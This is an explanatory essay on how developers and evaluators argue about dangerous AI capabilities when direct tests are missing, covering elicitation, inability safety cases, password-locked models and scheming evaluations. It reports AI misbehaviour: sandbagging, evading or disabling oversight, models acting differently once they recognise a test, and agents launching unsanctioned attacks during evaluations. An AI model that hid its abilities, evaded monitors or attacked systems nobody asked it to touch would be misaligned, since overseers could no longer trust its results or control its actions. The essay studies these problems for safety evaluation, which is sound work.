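# When an argument about an AI system's capabilities can replace a test

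## Capability, performance and the reasons to replace a test

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and governments and independent organisations run their own, because some abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon, call for safeguards as soon as a system has them. Often, though, nobody has run, or can run, the test that would settle whether a system has such an ability. The developer then infers the answer from other evidence, such as results from a similar model, a trend across earlier models, an account of how an attack would unfold, or the judgement of specialists. A regulator, an auditor or the company's own board has to decide whether to accept that reasoning in place of the test.

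In August 2026, OpenAI had to say whether its unreleased model Astra could help carry out a serious cyberattack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the relevant capability level, called Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessment, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and continued testing the model.

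A developer in this position can put the model in a simulated network and see how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which the rival developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

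The developer can instead reason from what people already know. For *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI, an outside research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered all the public evidence it could find on the same model to judge whether Anthropic's claims held up. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August combined the two approaches.

### The basic terms

*Performance* is what a system did in a particular test under particular conditions. Mythos Preview took over the whole simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. These results describe only those ten attempts, each of which had a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of words a model reads and writes).

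*Capability* is what a system can do under some realistic combination of prompting, tools, computing power and further training. It can exceed the system's performance on tests, because no test tries every combination. Mythos Preview was still improving when it hit the token limit, and AISI expected it to get further with a higher limit. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that a later version finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts.

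Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, how that capacity comes out on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965 and gives an example from language models. A false-belief test checks whether someone can follow what another person wrongly believes. A model without chat training may be unable to answer in the format the test requires, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible endings of the story may show that it tracks the belief. An evaluator can therefore go wrong by reading too much into an impressive output or by dismissing a capacity that does not appear in a familiar form. The second mistake is usually more dangerous when the capacity is for attacking networks.

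*Elicitation* is the effort to draw out a system's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual means:

- prompts that make the model break a task into parts
- access to a command line or the internet
- generating many answers and keeping the best
- a "scaffold", which is software that runs the model in a loop of planning and revision
- several copies of the model that criticise one another.

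AISI cites research in which such techniques improved results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. If testers do too little of this work, the system scores below what it can do, which is called under-elicitation.

Small losses from a tester's choices can add up to a large underestimate of what an AI system can do. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate this in *Frontier Lag* with nine choices, including the tools and the scaffold. If each choice lets the system show 95% of what it could, and the losses multiply, the test captures 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of the system's capability. At 90% each, it captures about 39%. They warn that these numbers are only illustrative, because real choices interact and can make up for one another. Their conclusion, which does not depend on the numbers, is that a capability claim that leaves out how the tester elicited the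 model is a claim about one test configuration.

The amount of elicitation needed depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. A well-funded criminal group can build better scaffolds and pay for more computing than a lone amateur, so AISI matches its elicitation to the skills and resources of different attackers. What counts as "realistic" in the definition of capability also depends on the attacker.

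*Propensity* is what a system tends to do when it can choose. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists propensities separately from capabilities. The capabilities it lists include offensive cyber skills and long-range planning, and the propensities include a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), more of a capability always helps performance, whereas a propensity can do damage by being too strong or too weak. For example, a cyber agent with too little initiative gives up at the first obstacle, while one with too much enters systems that nobody asked it to touch.

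An *argued capability claim* is a statement about a capability that is inferred from other evidence rather than tested directly. An example is "Astra can do at least what its predecessor could, since it scores higher on every related benchmark." The distinction is not always sharp, because drawing conclusions from a test can also require inference. AISI concluded from its simulation that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to one. This required a small inference from a simulated network to real ones. AISI declined to make the larger inference to well-defended systems.

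### What "under stress" covers

Claims about dangerous capabilities concern demanding conditions, and there are several kinds of demand.

Hostile users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) points out that users may together put more effort into the search than the evaluators did. Long tasks are also harder than their separate parts. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level exercises, each of which tests a specific skill in isolation, but only 30% of the time on the whole 32-step network. With more tools or compute, a model may also do better than it did in testing, since a user may connect it to software that the tester never tried or pay for a longer run.

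High stakes are difficult to reproduce in a test. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alert, whereas a real intruder may lose access for good.

A test may be too small to include rare inputs that a system will receive in use. Clymer and colleagues call rare inputs that make a system misbehave catastrophically "black swans". If one query in a million is a black swan, a test of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of including one, but a service that handles a billion queries will receive about a thousand.

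More compute and better tools raise what a system can achieve, while alert defenders lower it. A test under mild conditions can therefore give a result that is too high or too low, and anyone who extends that result by argument has to say which conditions change and how each change affects what the system can achieve.

### Did, could and would

Reports about AI systems often slide from saying that a system did something to saying that it could or would do it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Its evidence supports claims of all three kinds, and the three are quite clearly distinct.

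Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the problems or their solutions in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this set than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one attack it used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

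The Critical threshold refers to *many* hardened systems, so the claim that Astra could meet it goes beyond what Astra did. OpenAI generalized from a browser and an operating system to the wider class. This inference is plausible because both are difficult targets, but a reviewer may ask about it.

Whether Astra would attack something without being told to is a separate question. OpenAI tested this with honeypots, which are tempting targets placed around a very hard or impossible task. With no production safeguards in place, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But on 28 September, AISI reported that in a different simulation, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the victim relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be true, because the settings differ and a tendency that appears in one may not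 appear in another.

If a system did something, and neither contamination nor a faulty test explains the result, then the system was capable of it. But failing at a task does not by itself show that a system lacks the capability being tested. For example, Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second network, which imitates industrial control equipment. This is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network.

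A model's refusal to do something also doesn't show that it is unable to do it. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but refusing more often did not make it less able to write the attacks. Clymer and colleagues therefore separate the argument that a system cannot cause a catastrophe (an inability argument) from the argument that it could but will not. The two arguments need different evidence, and a hostile user who removes a model's refusals defeats only the second.

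### Why anyone would replace a test

There are five common reasons.

- Good tests take money and time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, had four business days with Astra before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, although a standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.
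- The test itself can be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation; AISI had given them internet access on purpose, as the software developer Simon Willison noted.
- Models outgrow tests. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have saturated AISI's cyber test environment, by The Decoder's account, and a test that every strong model passes cannot show which is stronger or how far its abilities extend.
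- A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI's own safety report on Astra names this as a limitation of its alignment results.
- Some decisions fall before the model exists. Developers who sign the EU code must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and nobody can test a model that nobody has trained.

These reasons for wanting an argument do not make any particular argument stronger, and some of them weaken arguments as well as tests. The jump in scores that saturated AISI's tests also broke with earlier trends, which makes forecasts from those trends less certain. If a model behaved differently because it recognised a test, an argument that uses the result to assess the model's successor repeats the error.

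### Where the practice comes from

Firms in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally showed that a system was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because it gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. The safety case developed as an alternative. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. It states an objective, the arguments that the system meets the objective, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument succeeds. Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence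 of how well they work, though most practitioners think them effective.

AI companies set the thresholds. OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that contains the Critical level, in December 2023. Under the current version, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the lower level, High, until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model at Critical, it must do so during development, whether or not it plans a release. A rule of this kind forces the company to make judgements early. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named the preliminary evidence about Astra as one of two developments that made its work on safeguards throughout training more urgent. The company did not settle whether Astra met the threshold until two weeks later.

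Written methods for AI safety cases followed in 2024, from Clymer and colleagues in March and Buhl and colleagues in October. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues already contains a capability claim that rests partly on argument. Their imagined developer tests the current model, adds an allowance for some further training and a year of expected improvement in prompts and scaffolds, and promises a new safety case once actual improvements have used up the allowance. The test covers the model in its current form, so the claim about what the model will be able to do after a year of improvements by its users rests on a forecast.

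In the same year, AISI held that arguments from capability evaluations were enough for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because existing models were too weak to pose them. It added that, in tests and arguments alike, a failure to find danger should be trusted only if there is a positive case that the search was good, for example that the people who tried to break the system were skilled and had reason to try hard.

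A test, then, needs a supporting argument before anyone can rely on it. The simulated network differs from a real company's, just as a similar model differs from the one being assessed. Relying on either kind of evidence means trusting an explanation of why the difference is small enough for the decision at hand. When a capability claim rests on argument, the reader must be able to tell what has to be true for the reasoning to be as trustworthy as the test it replaces.

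## How a capability evaluation is built

Evaluators have to reason about who might do harm, and how, before they can test anything, and again before they can draw a conclusion from the score. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure that AI developers follow for an existing model. Evaluators work out how the system could cause harm, design safe proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer holds back the release or stops training until it has dealt with the risk. If it can't, the developer treats the model as unlikely to be dangerous, usually without stating or defending that inference.

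### The steps and the links between them

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure more formally. Evaluators start from a threat model, which is a description of who or what could cause harm with the system and by which steps. From this they draw a graph with arrows showing which capabilities depend on which others. They choose tasks for each capability, use the results to estimate how likely it is that the model can do each task, and combine the estimates into a probability that it has the dangerous capability at the top of the graph. In practice, evaluators seldom draw the graph or assign explicit probabilities, so a reviewer can't see this part of the reasoning.

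With elicitation and the threshold as separate steps, the whole sequence looks like this:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Link to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Past attacks, specialists' knowledge | Attackers, methods and targets | Argued: these attacks need these abilities |
| Capabilities | The threat model | A list or graph of abilities | Mostly argued: a system that fails the tasks lacks the ability |
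| Proxy tasks | The list of abilities | Tasks that evaluators can run safely | Argued: the chosen tools, prompts and budget match what an attacker would have |
| Elicitation | The model, the tasks, tools and a budget | A set of attempts | Measured: what the model did. Argued: more effort would not have changed much |
| Scoring | The attempts | A score for each task and an overall score | Measured for each task, argued for the combination |
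| Threshold | The score and a line that marks danger | "Above" or "below" | Partly measured, if people have done the same tasks for comparison |
| Conclusion | The result and every earlier link | A claim about what someone could do with the system | Argued: the claim is good enough for the decision |

Clymer and colleagues give an example in which terrorists ask a chatbot for detailed instructions for making a bioweapon. The proxy task is a set of questions about bioweapon development, and the threshold is 50% correct answers. If a model gets 30%, that score is a measurement, but the developer has to argue that 50% is the right threshold, that a model which can't answer such questions can't write usable instructions, and that terrorists have no better way to use the model.

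A high score needs less support than a low one. In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. A developer who wants to conclude from a failed test that a model lacks a capability needs a longer argument.

### The six premises of an inability argument

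Clymer and colleagues break that argument into six premises:

1. A red team, which is a group that plays the attacker, has identified strategies by which users or the system itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted the system.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system that fails them cannot carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those tasks.
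4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at the tasks.
5. The system will go on failing the tasks for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and with the system.

Only the third premise is a test result. The first is a record of work, which a reviewer can check by reading the red team's list. Testing the model can't establish the other four, although experiments can support some of them.

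The second premise covers every way of carrying out a strategy. Experiments with people can show that the proxy tasks resemble the real ones, but they can't rule out an unforeseen way to cause the same harm without the tested skill.

The fourth premise concerns the test method, which is usually to train the model on examples of people doing the task. This can fail if the examples are too few or too alike, if the training has technical faults, or if the model could do the task in a way that the examples don't show. A very advanced system might also resist the training. Repeating the test doesn't establish whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to reveal it, because both can produce the same score.

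The fifth premise is about the future. A developer can forecast how the system's abilities will change, or monitor the system and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so a developer that makes the weights public has to rely on the forecast.

The sixth premise compares the red team with attackers the team has never met. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer identify the likely attackers and judge their resources and motivation. For harm that the system might plan by itself, they suggest testing how well the system plans. This gives some evidence, but the comparison still depends on judgement.

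Clymer and colleagues propose a safety margin to allow for these uncertainties. Evaluators also test easier versions of the dangerous task, and if the system fails those too, moderate errors in the other premises matter less. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, is so weak that hardly any error would matter. Clymer and colleagues therefore rate inability arguments as potentially very strong, but only for weak systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

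### One branch of a cyber safety case

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote an inability argument for cyberattacks as a tree of claims that a developer could fill in for a real model. They move down the tree mainly by splitting a broad claim into parts or by replacing a claim about the world with a claim about something similar, such as a test. Each move needs a supporting claim, either that the parts cover the whole claim or that the substitute is similar enough. They also mark "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it.

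The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel attacks, so the division is complete by definition. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so the claim about novel attacks rests on monitoring after release and on plans for revising the safety case and taking the system offline quickly. That claim is false if harm arrives faster than the developer can respond, or if commercial pressure stops the developer from shutting the system down.

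The conventional side splits into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues follow one in which a "technical non-expert" attacks critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. This person might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The claim is that the system can't make the non-expert as good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

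Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This reasoning would be wrong if the developer misjudged what is easy for an AI system, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that AI systems may have very different strengths from people. It would also be wrong if the relevant attack methods were secret, since governments don't disclose all of them. Because of how help is defined, a system would also pass if it let non-experts launch far more attacks at their existing skill level. Goemans and colleagues list this as a problem for further research.

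In the next claim, the developer replaces the real attack with two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. One set covers finding vulnerabilities and the other covers exploiting them. A task in the first set might be to identify which file contains a flaw, and then which code in that file. The claim is now that the system scores too low on these challenges to lift a non-expert to the apprentice's level.

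That claim supports the one above it only if the challenges predict success against real infrastructure and the threshold is in the right place. Evaluators can measure part of this by giving the challenges to non-experts and apprentices who have only an internet search. The comparison is misleading if the participants are less determined than real attackers. The results are also misleading if evaluators, under pressure to release the model, pick challenges that it does badly on. Scoring skills separately can also fail to show what the model can do by combining them.

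The developer then decides how to run the challenges. An AI agent can work alone or with hints from an evaluator, or people can use the system as an assistant. This choice is wrong if it leaves out a setup that attackers would use. For example, someone with technical skills could build an agent that can do more than that person could by chatting with the model.

This is the first step in the argument that depends on the model's own behaviour. The claim is that the model scored below the threshold in one particular setup. An error in running the test or reading its results would make this claim false, and an independent review can look for such errors.

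The score supports a claim about ability only if two further conditions hold. First, the elicitation must have been at least as thorough as the attacker's would be, which it probably wouldn't be if the attacker were a state with a private database of vulnerabilities to train on. Second, the model must not have done badly on purpose (sandbagged). Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but a developer can't assume the same of a newer model.

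Two supporting claims on this branch have no evidence, and Goemans and colleagues label them as assumptions. One is that the choice of tasks and the threshold are the only features of the proxies that matter. The other is that too little effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score might understate ability.

### Arguing that a model cannot scheme

When the worry is misuse, evaluators can at least compare themselves with a human attacker. They have no such yardstick for scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Balesni and colleagues divide the risk into three factors:

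P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome follows, if it does)

If the first factor is close to zero, the developer doesn't need to show anything about the other two. Evaluators can test for the first factor by giving the model a goal and a strong incentive to scheme. They check whether the model recognises that its overseer has opposing goals, and whether it responds by waiting for a better opportunity, evading or disabling the oversight, or trying to change the overseer's goals. They also check whether the reasoning is plain in the model's output, disguised there, or hidden inside the model.

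A developer who concludes that a model can't scheme because it failed the tests has to make the same assumptions as in other inability arguments: that the list of capabilities is complete, that the tasks cover the list and are realistic, and that there was enough elicitation. The developer also has to assume that a model that can't scheme won't cause the same kinds of harm as one that can. That could be false, because someone could train a model to insert flaws into code under certain conditions, and the model could then carry out a plan it couldn't have devised. A test of scheming ability can't detect this, so the developer needs other evidence, such as evidence that nobody tampered with the training data.

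Ruling out sandbagging can also involve circular reasoning. A developer can try to show that the model isn't capable of sandbagging, but Balesni and colleagues note that this argument doesn't work when the test is for the abilities that sandbagging requires.

In an imagined case, an AI developer uses an agent to build training datasets. Evaluators fine-tune the agent on a random half of their scheming tests and test it on the other half. It does well on most tests of open scheming and shows a basic ability to disguise its reasoning. Since nobody will always be watching that reasoning, the developer can't claim that the agent is unable to scheme undetected. The developer next argues that the agent couldn't do serious harm, but in a simulated attack it corrupts a dataset about half the time, so the developer has to rely on safeguards. The test results are enough to refute both inability arguments,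 though the opposite results would not have been enough to prove either one.

In a footnote, Balesni and colleagues say that a developer could in theory use an understanding of a system, instead of a capability test, to argue that it can't do something. For example, someone who knows GPT-2's architecture and training data can conclude that it can't process audio. They warn that it gets harder to argue that a system can't do something because it lacks a tool or kind of access as systems become more autonomous, since a system might obtain tools or access that its developer didn't give it.

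Google DeepMind published a scheming inability safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, which Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned system would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in). It then used proxy tasks to argue that the model lacked at least one of these, which would be enough to rule out such harm if both are required.

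For both abilities, the reviewers found that the test results moderately supported a narrow claim about the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that matters, that the model would lack the ability in actual use. Their reasons included the narrow set of situational-awareness tests and the lack of proof that the model had not sandbagged.

The premise that severe harm requires both abilities came from reasoning, not from testing the model. For stealth, DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues consider this analogy intuitive but say little evidence supports it. They cite two accidents in which one faulty change got through ordinary controls. A CrowdStrike update in July 2024 crashed 8.5 million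 computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release.

The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample to the idea that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. But it was an accident, so it doesn't show how easily someone could do the same on purpose. The Knight Capital case is a weaker counterexample because the loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

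The reviewers also point out that some of these abilities make a product more useful. DeepMind will therefore be working to increase abilities that its argument depends on the model lacking. The reviewers want the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

It isn't clear whether Google DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), the company still called its approach to misalignment "exploratory". Its current *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026 on the company's safety page, includes a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness.

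### Declare and justify

Barrett and colleagues could challenge the premise about stealth because DeepMind had written it down. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require this of every developer that relies on evaluations. They list three assumptions behind a claim that an existing model is safe:

- the evaluators have considered every relevant way of causing harm
- a system that fails the proxy tasks would also fail the dangerous ones
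- the evaluators have drawn out enough of the system's ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse, because the evaluators only have to do better than human attackers. The developer can help its evaluators by giving them advantages the public lacks, such as fine-tuning access and a version of the model without safety training. For systems that act on their own, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the second or third assumption, and they expect the first to be much harder to defend.

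Claims about future models depend on precursors, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions here:

- the evaluators have considered the ways in which the next models could cause harm
- the proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursors
- the dangerous abilities can't develop without the precursors
- the evaluators have drawn out the precursors adequately
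- the gap between precursor and danger is wide enough for the evaluators to notice in time
- the evaluators are tracking everything that raises capability, including data and algorithms as well as computing power
- their forecasts are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think it may be feasible to track what raises capability if developers are required to report honestly. They don't think anyone can yet rigorously justify that precursors must appear before the capabilities they lead to, or that the gap between the two is wide enough.

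Barnett and Thiergart propose that a developer publish its assumptions with a justification for each, leaving out anything that would give attackers ideas, and that outside experts review them. Development would stop if the evaluations revealed too much danger, or if the developer's list of assumptions was missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. Without adequate justification, they would not allow any inference about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests.

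Since they also believe many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, their rule could halt the development of high-risk systems. Goemans and colleagues are more accepting of gaps, and expect even an imperfect safety case to make decisions more rigorous.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case" in which assessors also ask which assumptions rule out other explanations of a measurement. The evidence they need would depend on how severe an error would be, whether it is reversible, and what alternatives exist. They would not always have to rule out every other explanation. This seems more workable than holding every assumption to the same demanding standard, though assessors would have more to judge and defend.

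A regulator can't avoid these judgements by insisting on a test. In *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, AISI says that anyone who uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe is implicitly making an inability argument, and that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the threshold. If a model fails even much easier versions of a dangerous task, the proxy tasks and the threshold can be somewhat wrong without changing the decision. But a small error in either could reverse the decision if the model scores just below the threshold, and the regulator then has to decide whether the links supported by argument are strong enough to rely on.

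## What a failed attempt at elicitation proves

A failed test is much weaker evidence about a capability than a successful one. One genuine success under a realistic setup proves that a system can do something, although it doesn't show how often the system would succeed. To prove that the system can't do it, testers would have to show that it fails under every realistic setup, and nobody can try them all.

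An argument that replaces a test should be as strong as the evidence the test could have provided. A demonstration that a system has a dangerous ability would be close to conclusive, so an argument that it has the ability should be too. An argument that the system lacks the ability replaces a search that found nothing. Such a search wouldn't have proved inability, so the argument doesn't have to either. But it has to cover what a reviewer would ask about the search: how thorough it was, whether the testers were as skilled as the likely attackers, how many attempts they made, and whether the model cooperated.

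### How testers draw out an ability

Better elicitation can matter more than a better model. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version on some multi-step tasks involving tools. They also cite Apollo Research, another evaluation group, which observed that models that fail without tools or a scaffold often succeed once testers provide them.

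Most of the methods on AISI's list, such as better prompts, tools and repeated attempts, leave the model's weights unchanged, but fine-tuning changes them. In supervised fine-tuning, testers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training rewards the good ones. Testers may also train the model to comply with harmful requests, so that they don't mistake a refusal for inability.

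Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both fail to bring out an ability the model has. Supervised fine-tuning depends on having enough good examples, which are expensive when only experts can write them. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, but it can reward a good strategy only if the model happens to try it.

AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare. Before an experiment, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They also make sure test material hasn't leaked into the data they use to tune the model. During elicitation, they fix any gross failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. Afterwards they report their findings in a standard format, including which techniques made no difference.

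Those negative results are probably the most useful part of the report for someone reading about a failed test, because they show how thoroughly the testers searched. They can't rule out a capability that the testers missed. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Guidance for outside evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that work on AI testing, also includes elicitation experiments as part of running an evaluation.

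Testers can also let a model work for longer and watch whether its score keeps rising. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) did this by using larger token budgets, condensing earlier text so that long runs could continue, and allowing repeated submissions. The paper treats its results as a conservative lower bound because it used only one scaffold and no elaborate search methods. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, extra compute helped only a little. The models may have lacked the knowledge, but the scaffold may also have been wrong for the task, or the automated judge may have failed to recognise better answers. So although a score that stops rising is better evidence of inability than a single low score, the test may still be what limits it.

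### Hiding a skill and trying to recover it

In an ordinary evaluation, nobody knows the model's true ability, so nobody can tell how much the elicitation missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability they have already measured and then trying to recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A model's score with the password shows how much a perfect elicitation method would recover without it. Fine-tuning on a small number of high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the skill, even when they all came from a narrow field. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning also worked in many cases, though less reliably.

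In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) hid skills in AI models and compared methods for eliciting them. They hid some skills behind a password and others by circuit breaking, which is training that disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen kinds of request. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reports that prompting brought out the real ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Testers who had stopped at prompting would have wrongly concluded that this model couldn't write the code.

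Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights, which normally makes a model worse. But when the researchers had instructed models to underperform, noise significantly raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, according to Mahran. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it did much damage to the underlying ability.

AI models can also underperform on purpose without being trained or told to, and a method that defeats an artificial lock may not work in those cases. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team of testers searched ten models for hidden abilities. It cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back because of goals they have developed or reasoning they do during the test. Ten models and one team are also too few to estimate how often such a search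 would succeed. Several promising techniques came only after the exercise, when the testers already knew which models were hiding abilities.

A developer whose methods have recovered hidden skills still has a better case than one that only lists its methods. But the evidence applies to a new model only if whatever is suppressing that model's performance resembles the locks in the experiments. The experiments also can't show whether a method would reveal an ability that nobody has seen the model use, because there is no known score to compare with.

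### Testers as stand-ins for attackers

How thorough the elicitation has to be depends on whom the claim covers. A *bounding adversary* is a team of testers at least as able to draw out the dangerous performance as anyone the claim covers, so if the team fails, those people should fail too. This is a more exact version of the sixth premise in the inability argument by Clymer and colleagues, which compares the red team with the likely attackers. A hundred skilled contractors working full time could probably stand in for the lone attackers who might use a chatbot, but not for a state intelligence agency.

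OpenAI tried to meet this condition before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in 2025. Anyone can download the weights of such a model and train it further. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that tests should therefore cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a retrained version.

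OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of several million dollars. The attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could afford to train it much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers first used reinforcement learning to remove the larger gpt-oss model's refusals. They then trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with access to a command line.

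Overall, the modified models scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold in both fields. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss hadn't reached High even after this training, and the results contributed to the decision to release it.

This is good evidence about attackers who might have tried the same thing at the time, because few of them would have had training methods as good as OpenAI's. Parts of the case still rest on argument. OpenAI didn't do this training for AI self-improvement, the third risk its framework covers. It reasoned that the model was far from the High threshold and that a little more training was unlikely to change this much. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other developers' open-weight models to estimate how much risk it would add. They acknowledge that they underestimated the worst those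 models could do, because they didn't give them the same training.

Testers find it much harder to match attackers over a long period. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests whenever better scaffolds or training methods appear, and can restrict or withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. The testers then have to match attackers only until the next round of tests. Once the weights are public, a claim of inability with no time limit covers everyone who will ever work on the model, including people using methods that don't exist yet, and no team of testers can match the whole research community over several years.

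A claim about a released model is easier to defend if it names the attackers and the period it covers. OpenAI's results support a claim about well-funded attackers who used the methods of 2025. A claim about later years needs a forecast of how much those methods will improve.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose that the elicitation is as good as it needs to be and the model fails every attempt. The number of attempts still limits what the testers can conclude. If the model's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

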